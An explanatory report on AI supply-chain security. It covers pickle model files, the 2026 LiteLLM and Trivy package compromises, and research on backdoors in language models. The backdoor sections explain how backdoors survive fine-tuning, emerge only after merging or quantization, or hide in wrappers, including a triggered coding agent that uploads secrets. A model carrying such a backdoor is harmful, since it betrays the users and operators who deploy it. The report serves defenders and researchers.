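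Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), published in January, describes a later flaw in which a malicious file loaded in restricted mode could corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0. An allowlist makes an attack much harder, but the loader still has to process instructions that an attacker may have written, and a bug in the loader can make an attack possible again.

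The restriction also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that the restricted mode would refuse to load. Users downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries, including Nvidia's NeMo and the text-processing library flair, turn the restriction off so that their models will load. Their users lose the protection even if their copy of PyTorch is up to date.

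Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reduce this problem. It analyses a library's source code to work out which functions the library's models need, then creates an allowlist for that library. In their tests, PickleBall blocked all 84 files they had labelled malicious and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, adding about 2.6% to the loading time. Qin and colleagues later judged one of the 84 to be harmless. An attacker could still try to do damage by combining functions on the allowlist.

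*SafePickle* (2026) trains a machine-learning classifier to recognise malicious pickle files, which avoids the need for per-library lists. On PickleBall's data, the classifier reached an F1 score of 81.2%, against 76.1% for PickleBall. It also correctly classified nine evasive models built with the techniques of Liu and colleagues.

### Storing only numbers

Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in 2022, leaves out the instructions. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which presents an encrypted format based on it, describes the layout as a short prefix, a text header and then the raw numbers. The header gives each table's name, number type, shape and position in the file. For a 2 × 2 table of 32-bit numbers, the position might be the first 16 bytes of the data. The loader copies those bytes into a table of that shape. The format has no instruction that would make the loader fetch or call a function.

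The safetensors format stops a model file from running code when it is loaded, but it doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights. If Gu and colleagues had saved their altered sign detector in this format, it would have loaded safely and still misread stop signs that had a yellow square on them. Converting a backdoored pickle model to safetensors also preserves the backdoor, because the conversion copies the weights.

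The protection also covers only the safetensors file. A repository's own Python files can still harm the computer if the user allows them to run. Many repositories also keep an old pickle copy of the model, and a user who loads that copy is not protected. A programming error in the loader could be dangerous, although independent security audits have examined safetensors. Within those limits, safetensors is a stronger defence than scanning because nobody has to recognise the malicious function. In April 2026 the format moved to the PyTorch Foundation, as Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced.

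### How common is pickle in 2026?

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle models in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. This is the closest figure here, since no study in this report measures the share of all Hugging Face models that use pickle in 2026.

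Earlier studies found much higher shares, but they counted different things.

| Date | What the researchers counted | Share using pickle |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 (Zhao and colleagues) | Model files of all ages and popularity | About 55% |
| March 2025 (Kellas and colleagues) | Popular repositories of all ages | 44.9% |
| July 2025 to June 2026 (Qin and colleagues) | Popular repositories created in that year | 9.3% |

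The table suggests that most publishers of new, popular models now choose formats other than pickle. The 9.3% in the last row isn't pickle's share of the whole hub, because that row leaves out every older model. Pickle's share of all popular repositories would be roughly a third, or just under, if the newer ones were added to the 16,661 in the March 2025 survey and those were all still popular and unchanged in mid-2026.

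Older models still matter because people still download them. In March 2025, users downloaded repositories with only pickle models more than 400 million times. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors versions had another 1.7 billion downloads, though we can't tell from that total which version people opened.

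## How does a poisoned package reach suppliers and their customers?

A safe file format protects the computer that opens a model, but the program that opens the model is made of packages, and an attacker can put hostile code in one of them. In March 2026, two malicious releases of LiteLLM stayed on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, for two and a half hours. LiteLLM connects applications to more than 100 language-model services, and companies can run it as a shared server that holds their keys for all of those services. An attacker who breaks into one such server gets every key at once, as PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, points out.

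### How one release spreads

Suppose the furniture retailer's chatbot uses an agent framework, a package for building programs in which a language model operates tools. The framework depends on LiteLLM, so the installer fetches that too, although nobody at the retailer chose it. *When security scanners become the weapon*, an advisory from the security company Integrity360, lists CrewAI, DSPy, MLflow and OpenHands among the packages that bring in LiteLLM this way. In the projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, about 59% of the packages were present only because another package depended on them.

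A developer can avoid some of this risk by doing without a package. When attackers poisoned Mistral's Python package in May 2026, LiteLLM's users were safe from it because, according to LiteLLM, its software contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the package.

A dependency list can name an exact version or a range. If the framework requires LiteLLM 1.80 or later, the installer normally picks the newest release that fits. Developers like ranges because they get bug fixes without extra work, and because it is easier to find a version that works for two packages that share a dependency. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, a malicious release, 1.82.7, replaced 1.82.6 as the newest. Anyone who installed the framework just after that received the malicious version without changing their own code.

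Build pipelines make such installs frequent. A pipeline often starts on an empty machine and installs every package again, either on a schedule or whenever a developer changes the code. If it runs at regular intervals of length T, and a malicious release is available for a time W, the chance that at least one run falls within that time is:

$$P = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{W}{T}\right)$$

The March releases were available for 152 minutes. A pipeline that accepted the newest version had about an 11% chance of fetching one of them if it ran once a day, and was certain to fetch one if it ran every two hours.

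Many pipelines accepted the newest version. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), developers and their pipelines normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or roughly 1,700 times a minute. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious releases, or about 780 a minute, and concluded that 40% to 50% of all installs took whatever version was latest.

Some of these pipelines publish their own packages using a publishing token, a secret string that the registry accepts in place of a password. If malicious code in a dependency copies that token, the attacker can publish a malicious release of the pipeline's package, whose users may hold publishing tokens too. PyPI expects attackers to repeat this cycle for as long as it yields new credentials.

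### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Developers run it inside their build pipelines, where it can access the pipeline's secrets. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes the actions of the attackers, a group called TeamPCP, from 19 to 27 March.

On 19 March, the attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious release, Trivy 0.69.4, which Trivy's release system then copied to several download sites. They also altered two components that run Trivy inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for build pipelines. Developers often select a version of such a component by its tag, a label that the owner can move. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on one component, and all seven on the other, to malicious code. Pipelines set to use an old, trusted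 version through one of these tags therefore ran the attackers' code the next time they started.

That code copied credentials from the pipeline machine's memory and files and sent them to a web address that resembled Aqua's. If the upload failed, the code could use the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository and leave the stolen data there for the attackers to collect.

By 20 March, the attackers were spreading a self-replicating package, or worm, through npm, the main registry for JavaScript. On each infected machine, the worm searched for npm publishing tokens and identified the packages each token could publish. It raised the last part of each package's version number, kept the original description so the page looked normal, and published the package with the malicious code inside. Version ranges commonly accept this small increase, so other people's installers would pick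 up the new release and the worm could start again on their machines.

A worm can spread without waiting for an attacker to sort through stolen credentials by hand. If each infected package leads to tokens for two more, the tenth generation contains 1,024 packages. If each leads to fewer than one more on average, the outbreak dies out. A single token can give access to many packages, and Datadog counted 28 infected packages under one publisher's name and 16 under another's.

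On 22 March, the web address that controlled the worm also served a script aimed at Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The script erased machines whose time zone and language settings suggested they were in Iran and installed a backdoor on others. The same day, the attackers got into Aqua's internal GitHub account and renamed 44 repositories. On 23 March, they altered two pipeline components and two code-editor extensions from Checkmarx, another company that sells security scanners.

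LiteLLM's developers also ran Trivy in their build pipeline, and PyPI's report says this exposed a publishing token. On 24 March, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers appear to have bypassed the company's pipeline and uploaded both releases directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the tampering. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, treats a mismatch between source code and package as a risk in itself. LiteLLM's staff later compared 20 earlier PyPI releases, from 1.81.3 to 1.82.6, with their source code and found no tampering.

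The two malicious releases of LiteLLM had different triggers. Version 1.82.7 carried the hostile code in the part that runs the shared server, so the code ran only when an application used that part. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so starting any Python program in the same environment ran the hostile code, even if the program was unrelated to LiteLLM.

The code gathered cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and pipeline secrets, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. It then installed a background service that kept checking for further programs to run, and tried to spread to other machines through Kubernetes. On 27 March, two malicious releases of Telnyx, a package for telephone services, appeared on PyPI. They hid part of their code in a sound file, but used the same public key as the LiteLLM releases to encrypt stolen data.

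### Downloads and victims

LiteLLM's security update and its *Security Townhall Updates* both say the March releases were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI received the upload and imposed the quarantine. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check for the malicious versions, a cautious window much longer than its 40-minute estimate.

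The number of victims may be lower or higher than the 119,000 downloads. One pipeline can download the same release many times in a morning, and version 1.82.7 was harmless to applications that never used the shared server. But a company's internal mirror may download a package once and pass it on to hundreds of machines. G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026), published in August, says "hundreds of thousands of systems" may have downloaded the releases. This figure describes possible exposure and is well above PyPI's count.

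The confirmed victims are suppliers whose packages or pipeline components the attackers altered, including Aqua, Checkmarx, LiteLLM, Telnyx and several npm publishers. A customer that downloaded an altered component has reason to investigate, but the download alone does not make it a confirmed victim. Datadog advises companies to assume that every credential on an affected machine has leaked unless they can prove that the malicious code never ran.

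### The second LiteLLM compromise

Six days after the March attack, LiteLLM's developers released a clean version from a new pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks. They also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. These changes made it harder to repeat the direct upload to PyPI, but in October an attacker took over the new pipeline.

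*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced this to 27 May, when someone mistakenly put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running coding agents. The staff quickly removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later.

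The internal system held an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave the attacker control of every repository. GitHub normally asks an owner to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but it doesn't do so for this kind of token. The attacker then ran automated jobs in two internal repositories to steal the tokens of two more engineers.

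On 21 October, the attacker tried to make the pipeline fetch LiteLLM's code from a different repository. The project's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the new source was "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the genuine "BerriAI/litellm". The official pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0.

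Normally, an account that works only on one device in LiteLLM's office has to approve each release. That week, the company had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release together. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Keeping the rule would probably not have stopped the attack, because the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove it, though Jensen and Wang think this would have left more obvious traces.

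The release appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC, and the first container images, which are ready-to-run bundles of an application and its packages, followed at 11:46. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, which was 6 a.m. on the American west coast, and PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23. The malicious images stayed available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

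The security company Wiz estimated that the poisoned package was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. This is stronger evidence of harm than the download count, because the logins must have come from real users.

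### The agent-framework releases and earlier cases

On 17 November 2026, two malicious releases of agent-framework, the package that installs Microsoft's framework for building AI agents, appeared on PyPI. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports an exposure window of about 45 minutes, starting at 20:35 UTC. A project that required version 1.26 or later could install either release. Both stole credentials every time Python started, as LiteLLM 1.82.8 had.

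The security company Aikido says a 45-minute window "adds up" for a package with about 190,000 downloads a month, though that is only about 200 downloads at the average rate. Even one of those could have been in a pipeline that publishes software to many other companies, and both releases searched for pipeline secrets.

Attackers had exploited similar weaknesses for years. In 2020, customers of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, learned that official releases they had been installing for months contained a backdoor. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a package named torchtriton to PyPI, and people who installed PyTorch's nightly test releases got it instead of PyTorch's own dependency of the same name. According to PyPI, attackers got into the build pipeline of Ultralytics, an image-recognition package, in December 2024 and then obtained its publishing token.

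### Fixing exact versions

The exposure times in the 2026 cases make it possible to test the usual defences.

| Malicious release | Time available | Upload to first report | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 19 min | Over 119,000 |
| Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 on PyPI | 3 h 42 min | 1 h 45 min | – |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | 1 h 44 min | 27 min | About 49,000 |
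| LiteLLM 1.107.0 as a container image | 2 h 34 min | 20 min | – |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 on PyPI | About 45 min | – | – |

A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package that an application installs, including indirect dependencies. The installer refuses any file with a different hash. A lock file created before each attack would have kept out every PyPI release in the table, because it would have specified the older version. LiteLLM's official container image provides partial evidence for this. The developers had fixed the versions of the image's dependencies, and people who used the image escaped the March attack.

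The Trivy attack shows why the hash matters as well as the version. Developers who had chosen a fixed tag still received malicious code because the attackers moved the tag. Those who had specified the source code's hash would have kept the old code. Similarly, in October, the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" for LiteLLM's container images all led to the malicious image, but a user who had specified an older image's hash would not have received it.

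A matching hash shows only that a file is the same as the one the developer recorded. If someone refreshes the lock file while a malicious release is available, the lock file will record that release's hash, and the check will pass. Pinning therefore reduces how often a team risks picking up a malicious release, but it doesn't make any single refresh safer. By the formula above, a team that refreshed its lock file every 30 days had about a 0.35% chance of picking up the March releases, while a pipeline that took the newest version every two hours was certain to.

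Developers who pin a version also keep its bugs. After the March attack, LiteLLM recommended version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later verified release. In April, it announced a flaw in every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 that let an attacker insert database commands into the code that checks users' keys. The eight newest releases that had passed LiteLLM's tampering check all had this flaw. A team that had pinned 1.82.6 was safe from the malicious releases but exposed to the flaw until it moved to 1.83.7 or later.

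### Waiting before accepting a release

Installers can also ignore releases younger than a chosen age, and PyPI gives three days as an example. The installer uv already had such a setting when PyPI published its report in April, and pip, the standard Python installer, was due to gain one that month. Even a one-day wait, more than six times the longest exposure in the table, would have kept out all the malicious PyPI releases of LiteLLM, Telnyx and agent-framework, so waiting a week would have added no protection in these cases.

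This defence depends on someone else examining the new release first. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM in March, and fewer users would have been able to notice a problem if everyone had waited. But security companies can inspect new packages without using them in their products, and a researcher at one of them reported the October release after 27 minutes. Waiting helps much less when malicious code stays hidden for months, as it did at SolarWinds. An installer's age setting also wouldn't have stopped the altered Trivy tags, because GitHub Actions fetched those components without a Python installer.

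Waiting to install a new release is most harmful when that release fixes a serious flaw. On 6 October 2026, LiteLLM's developers completed a fix for a critical flaw that affected only customers with an enterprise licence. Anyone who could reach such a customer's server over the network could become its administrator without logging in, and in some configurations could then run their own code on it.

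When LiteLLM (2026) announced its private registry later that month, it said it now expects attacks to start immediately after a public release, whereas they used to start after the security advisory. An attacker can ask an AI model to compare the old and new code and work out what the developers fixed. A customer who waits three days to install a public fix therefore gives attackers three days to use the flaw.

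Exceptions for security fixes reduce this problem. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose new versions of dependencies, skip the waiting period for security releases by default. These tools generally identify security releases by their advisories, so a fix published before its advisory may still have to wait. If a server is exposed to the internet, its developer may do better to read the changes and install that release early, and keep the waiting period for everything else.

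LiteLLM gave enterprise customers the October fix through a private registry and kept the flaw secret from 6 to 27 October, so that they had time to install the fix before attackers could study it. Customers on the private release also avoided the malicious version 1.107.0.

LiteLLM had to build, test and publish everything twice, and for three weeks its release engineers did little else. The secrecy lasted a week longer than planned because the company struggled to make sure every customer had installed the fix. It also relaxed the approval rule because it was pushing for faster bug fixes in the same period. LiteLLM's list of announcements says a permanent private registry opened on 12 November.

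### Quarantine and replacing credentials

Quarantine protects people who have not yet downloaded a release, including those who take no precautions of their own, so its value depends on speed. In March, PyPI took 72 minutes to act after the first report. If downloads were spread evenly, acting immediately would have prevented about 56,000 of the 119,000 downloads in March and about 36,000 of 49,000 in October. The October share is larger because the first report came much sooner.

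PyPI has automated part of this process. It gives more weight to reports from trusted researchers, which can trigger a quarantine without waiting for staff. The automatic system handled the Telnyx attack, but the quarantine came 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, longer than in the LiteLLM case. PyPI could lower the threshold for a quarantine, but false reports could then more easily block a package that thousands of companies need.

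Replacing leaked credentials would have stopped the chain of attacks earlier. In March, LiteLLM had at most five days to do this between the Trivy attack and the malicious releases, and its staff first had to realise that their pipeline had run the altered scanner. They had no such excuse in October, because they had known since May about the exposed master key, and revoking it alone would have closed the route the attacker used.

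Customers had much less time. In October, less than three hours passed between PyPI's quarantine and the first known attempts to use stolen Amazon logins. Datadog recommends starting with the credentials that can publish code, control pipelines, read shared secrets or create new cloud servers. It also tells companies to inspect anything they recently published from an affected machine, since the attack may spread to their own customers.

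Short-lived tokens make this less urgent because a stolen one soon expires, but they don't protect a pipeline while malicious code is running inside it. For example, the second agent-framework release tried to obtain the temporary identity token that a GitHub pipeline can request. Trusted Publishers uses the same kind of token to decide who may publish a package.

### Copies that outlast the release

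Withdrawing a release stops new downloads from the registry but doesn't remove existing copies. A container image built during the March attack may include the malicious version of LiteLLM, and anyone who starts that image later will run the malicious version without contacting PyPI. A company's internal mirror or build cache can also keep supplying a withdrawn package. If a developer recorded the package's hash in a lock file during the attack, the cached copy will pass the hash check.

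Installing a clean version over the malicious one may not be enough either. The March releases created a background service outside LiteLLM's own folder, so it could remain after the user removed the package. After the October attack, PyTorchKR told users to delete the malicious files first, then install version 1.106.2 and replace every secret the machine could reach. For critical systems, Datadog recommends rebuilding from a known-clean image with all dependencies pinned to exact versions.

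## How far do unsafe models spread, and can they be traced?

Copies of a poisoned package or model can remain after it is withdrawn, and people also build new models from old ones. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a count of where risky models end up. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They searched for these models in public code, in software packages, among fine-tuned descendants and in Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

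| Where they looked | Flagged models in use there | What uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models with 22,963 downloads in all |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

### What a flag means

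"Flagged" means that a scanner reported a risk. Scanners often raise false alarms, so this is much weaker than proof of malice. The most referenced model in the October study, accounting for 976 of the 21,313 places, is one that Hugging Face made for automated tests.

The second-ranked model is a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, which the scanner flagged because its pickle file could run code. It appears in 449 repositories, including the one for Activepieces, a workflow tool that is also distributed as container images built from that code. Developers have fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which have moved to safetensors.

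Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether developers load flagged models in a way that would let the reported risk do harm, and found that 553 of 554 relevant loading paths met the conditions. However, they counted a path as unsafe if the code left out a protective setting. Some of those paths call PyTorch's loader without specifying its restricted mode, which is now the default, so a user with a recent version is better protected than the count implies. The check covered 289 models, none of which the scanner had flagged for a backdoor. The study is therefore informative about files that run code but provides almost no evidence about hidden behaviour in weights.

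To see how developers use these models, the researchers traced each model's name through 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code. Some developers pass the name straight to a loading function. Others store it in a variable first, pass it to a function of their own, or make loading depend on a practical condition, such as whether the computer already has a copy. The code in these patterns never checked a hash or the model's origin. The search kept only the most common patterns in each framework, so it could have missed a few projects that do, but such checks are evidently rare.

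### What survives fine-tuning

A developer who saves retrained weights as safetensors leaves any dangerous pickle code behind, but a backdoor can still pass to the new model.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well backdoors persist in models that fix software bugs. A comment in a code file triggered the backdoor, which made the model upload the project's secrets to an attacker. The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first by fine-tuning them on clean examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

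They also built a version that an attacker strengthens before release. The idea follows from what one step of clean training does to the backdoor's loss, which is low when the backdoor works:

$$L_{bd}(\theta - \eta\, g_{clean}) \approx L_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\,(g_{bd}\cdot g_{clean})$$

Here η is the learning rate, and the last term multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose η is 0.01 and the clean gradient is (1, 0). If the backdoor's gradient is (−2, 1), the product is −2 and the backdoor's loss rises by 0.02, so clean training weakens the backdoor. If the backdoor's gradient is (2, 1), the loss falls by 0.02 and clean training strengthens the backdoor. An attacker can therefore start with a lower backdoor loss, or adjust the weights so that the product is positive more often.

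Before the developer's training, the ordinary backdoor worked on every triggered input. The table gives its success rate afterwards.

| Weights | Backdoor | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Strengthened | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
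| 30 billion | Strengthened | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the unsafe behavior, and reinforcement learning hardly changed what remained. Even a 20% success rate can be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If attempts succeed independently, five give a 67% chance of at least one success.

The largest model is a weaker example than it appears in the table, because any customer who tested it would notice the drop in performance. It solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks before the researchers inserted the backdoor and 5% to 7% afterwards.

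Other recent results fall in the same range. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that typical backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that leaks the application's hidden instructions still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on news classification. The classifier's accuracy was 91.55%, against 91.68% for one built from a clean model, so its accuracy would have given the owner no reason to suspect a backdoor.

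A developer who suspects a backdoor can train against it without knowing its trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed a second backdoor in an already backdoored 8-billion-parameter model, then trained the model to ignore it. Installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, and the retraining removed almost all the rest. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors at once, installing another erased only about 36% of them. The experiments used one model, and a developer who doesn't know the original trigger can't confirm that the treatment worked.

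### Merging

Developers can also combine several fine-tuned models without any training. They take the change each one made to a shared base model, and add a weighted combination of those changes to the base:

$$\theta_{merged} = \theta_{base} + \lambda\sum_i(\theta_i - \theta_{base})$$

Merging often dilutes ordinary backdoors, as averaging does in federated learning. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, designed one that appears only after merging. In a simplified example, a model refuses harmful requests as long as a certain weight stays below 0.60. The attacker sets it to 0.59, and merging pushes it over the threshold. In a real model the boundary involves many weights, so the attacker develops the backdoor using simulated merges, choosing the ones that make it hardest to activate.

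On its own, the altered model refused every harmful request in the test, with or without the trigger. Once it was merged with one or two clean models, the merged model complied with 86% to 96% of the triggered requests. An older attack, adapted for comparison, never exceeded 47% after merging. The detector used in the test did no better than roughly chance on the altered model but worked well on the merged one. A hub that scans each upload separately would therefore miss the problem, and the developer who merges the models is the first person who could find it.

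An attacker can also split the tampering between two models. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each model carries half of a change that disables refusals, disguised by further changes that cancel out when someone merges the pair. Merged pairs answered harmful requests 72% to 85% of the time without a trigger, against 2% to 24% for unaltered pairs. The paper describes the separate models as about as safe as the originals, but its results for Llama contradict this. One altered Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 26.3% of requests, up from 3.1%, and one altered Llama 3 model to 23.3%, up from 1.0%. The attack works only if the victim chooses both of the attacker's models to merge.

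### Compression and adapters

Many users quantize a model before running it, which means rounding its weights so that they take up less memory. In the simplest version, each weight w moves to the nearest multiple of a step s:

$$Q(w) = s\cdot\text{round}(w/s)$$

Quantization rounds a model's weights, so with a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.537 becomes 0.5. The evidence is mixed on whether this rounding destroys a delicate backdoor. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), every backdoor tested still worked more than 90% of the time after quantization. A detector found a backdoor in two in ten runs before 8-bit quantization and in none afterward.

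*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes backdoors that AI agents wrote directly into the weights of models that process images. One of them worked 96% of the time after 4-bit quantization but stopped working after 8-bit quantization, which preserves the weights more accurately. In some other models, quantization removed the backdoor but left the model unable to handle ordinary inputs. Quantization is therefore not a reliable way to remove backdoors.

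Quantization can also activate a backdoor. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes models that behave normally until the user quantizes them, much as the models of Chen, Peng and colleagues misbehaved only after compilation. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes the same kind of attack triggered by pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some weights to zero. Quantizing the pruned model barely weakened the attack, and in some cases strengthened it.

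Until recently, attacks triggered by quantization required control of the whole model. The attack in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) needs only an adapter, which users can download separately from the base model. The attacker trains the adapter to behave well with the base model's original weights and badly with their rounded versions. For example, it might work normally when a base weight is 0.537 but label prohibited content as safe or call the wrong function when that weight is rounded to 0.5. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the base model or know which quantization method the victim uses. The researchers recommend comparing the adapter's answers on the original and quantized base models, and repeating the test whenever the quantization settings change.

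### Harmless parts that are harmful together

The same problem can arise in the text files around a model. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) left the weights alone and altered the wrapper (the code that prepares the model's input and formats its answer) and a settings file that the wrapper reads.

Researchers hid a marker in the wrapper and put two fingerprints in the settings file, one of the marker and one of the wrapper's own text. When the application runs, the wrapper recalculates both fingerprints and changes the model's answer only if both match. The settings file on its own is just a list of values, and the wrapper does nothing unusual without the right settings, so a reviewer who checks each file separately may approve both. The researchers built this around fifteen models, including some available only through a company's online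 service.

The attack is more limited than its name suggests, because it changes the answer only after the model has produced it, for example by adding text at the top. Publishing the two files is also not enough, because the marker's fingerprint depends on a secret key that someone has to supply on the machine where the application runs. An attacker who can get altered code into an application can already do a lot of damage without a settings file. The second file only adds concealment, and a reviewer who reads the two files together can still find the hidden branch.

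### Getting the wrong model

All of these attacks require somebody to choose the attacker's model, and the easiest way to make that happen is to use a trusted name. On 7 May 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) explains that the uploader had copied the genuine description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Safetensors would not have prevented the theft, because users ran the script themselves.

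The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated, so they are a poor measure of the number of victims. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. The inflated numbers were part of the attack, since people use popularity to judge whether a model is genuine.

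Hugging Face removed the repository after the report. Six more repositories, uploaded on 24 April under another account, contained a nearly identical script. The script took its commands from a public web page, so the attacker could change what it did without changing the repository, and daily comparisons of the repository's hash would not have detected this.

A program can also receive the wrong model when it requests the correct name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, reported that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. Programs usually request a model by account and model name, such as "DentalAI/toothfAIry", a made-up example from the paper. If DentalAI deletes its account, a stranger can register the account name, upload a different model under the old model name and wait for existing programs to fetch it.

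In that case, the developers at least see an error before the stranger takes over the address. If DentalAI first transferred the model to a new owner, they get no such warning, because Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address. The redirect stops once somebody recreates the old address, and the program keeps running with the stranger's model.

Researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They registered one from each and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, which gave them access to the machines that ran it. They did this as a demonstration and removed their code afterwards. They also found thousands of public code repositories that referred to names open to re-registration. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose owners have disappeared.

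Developers can protect themselves by requesting an exact revision of the model, identified by its hash, as a lock file does for packages. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a vetted copy in storage the company controls.

### Can anyone recall a bad model?

Suppose Hugging Face discovers a backdoor in the model behind the furniture retailer's chatbot and deletes it. The retailer fine-tuned its own copy months ago, so its chatbot keeps running. To warn the retailer, someone would need a list of everything built from the deleted model.

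The hub's "base model" label is the closest thing to such a list, and uploaders fill it in themselves. Only 3,765 of the 16,977 flagged models (22.2%) had a parent listed. Some of the others may have no parent, but a missing label doesn't prove that, and a private copy like the retailer's has no public label at all. The count of 419 descendants relies on these labels, so it is probably too low. Nguyen and colleagues describe their figures as a likely lower bound for similar reasons. They counted what publishers declared, whether or not it was true.

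Tracing unsafe models was already a problem before the current wave of attacks. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could automate the withdrawals, because no software linked the dataset to the models. Merging models makes their origins harder to record, since a merged model has several parents, each with its own history.

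### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of components, usually with the name, version, supplier and hash of each. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have added fields for AI since 2023, so a supplier can also list a model's training datasets, parent model, intended use and test results. If the retailer kept a bill of materials, its staff could search it for the deleted model within minutes.

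The list contains only what the supplier discloses. It can't reveal a backdoor that the supplier doesn't know about, and suppliers often have commercial or legal reasons to keep training data secret. Existing proposals describe one model or dataset at a time, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, and don't connect them into a family tree that someone could follow from a bad model to its descendants. A list that names a genuine base model and an adapter is also the same whether or not the user has quantized the base, and the adapter attack exploits the difference between those two cases.

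Models that run on a supplier's servers are even harder to trace, because the supplier can change the weights without changing the name that the customer records. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding public vulnerability records for models, so that a warning about one model also reaches people who use models derived from it.

### Legal duties

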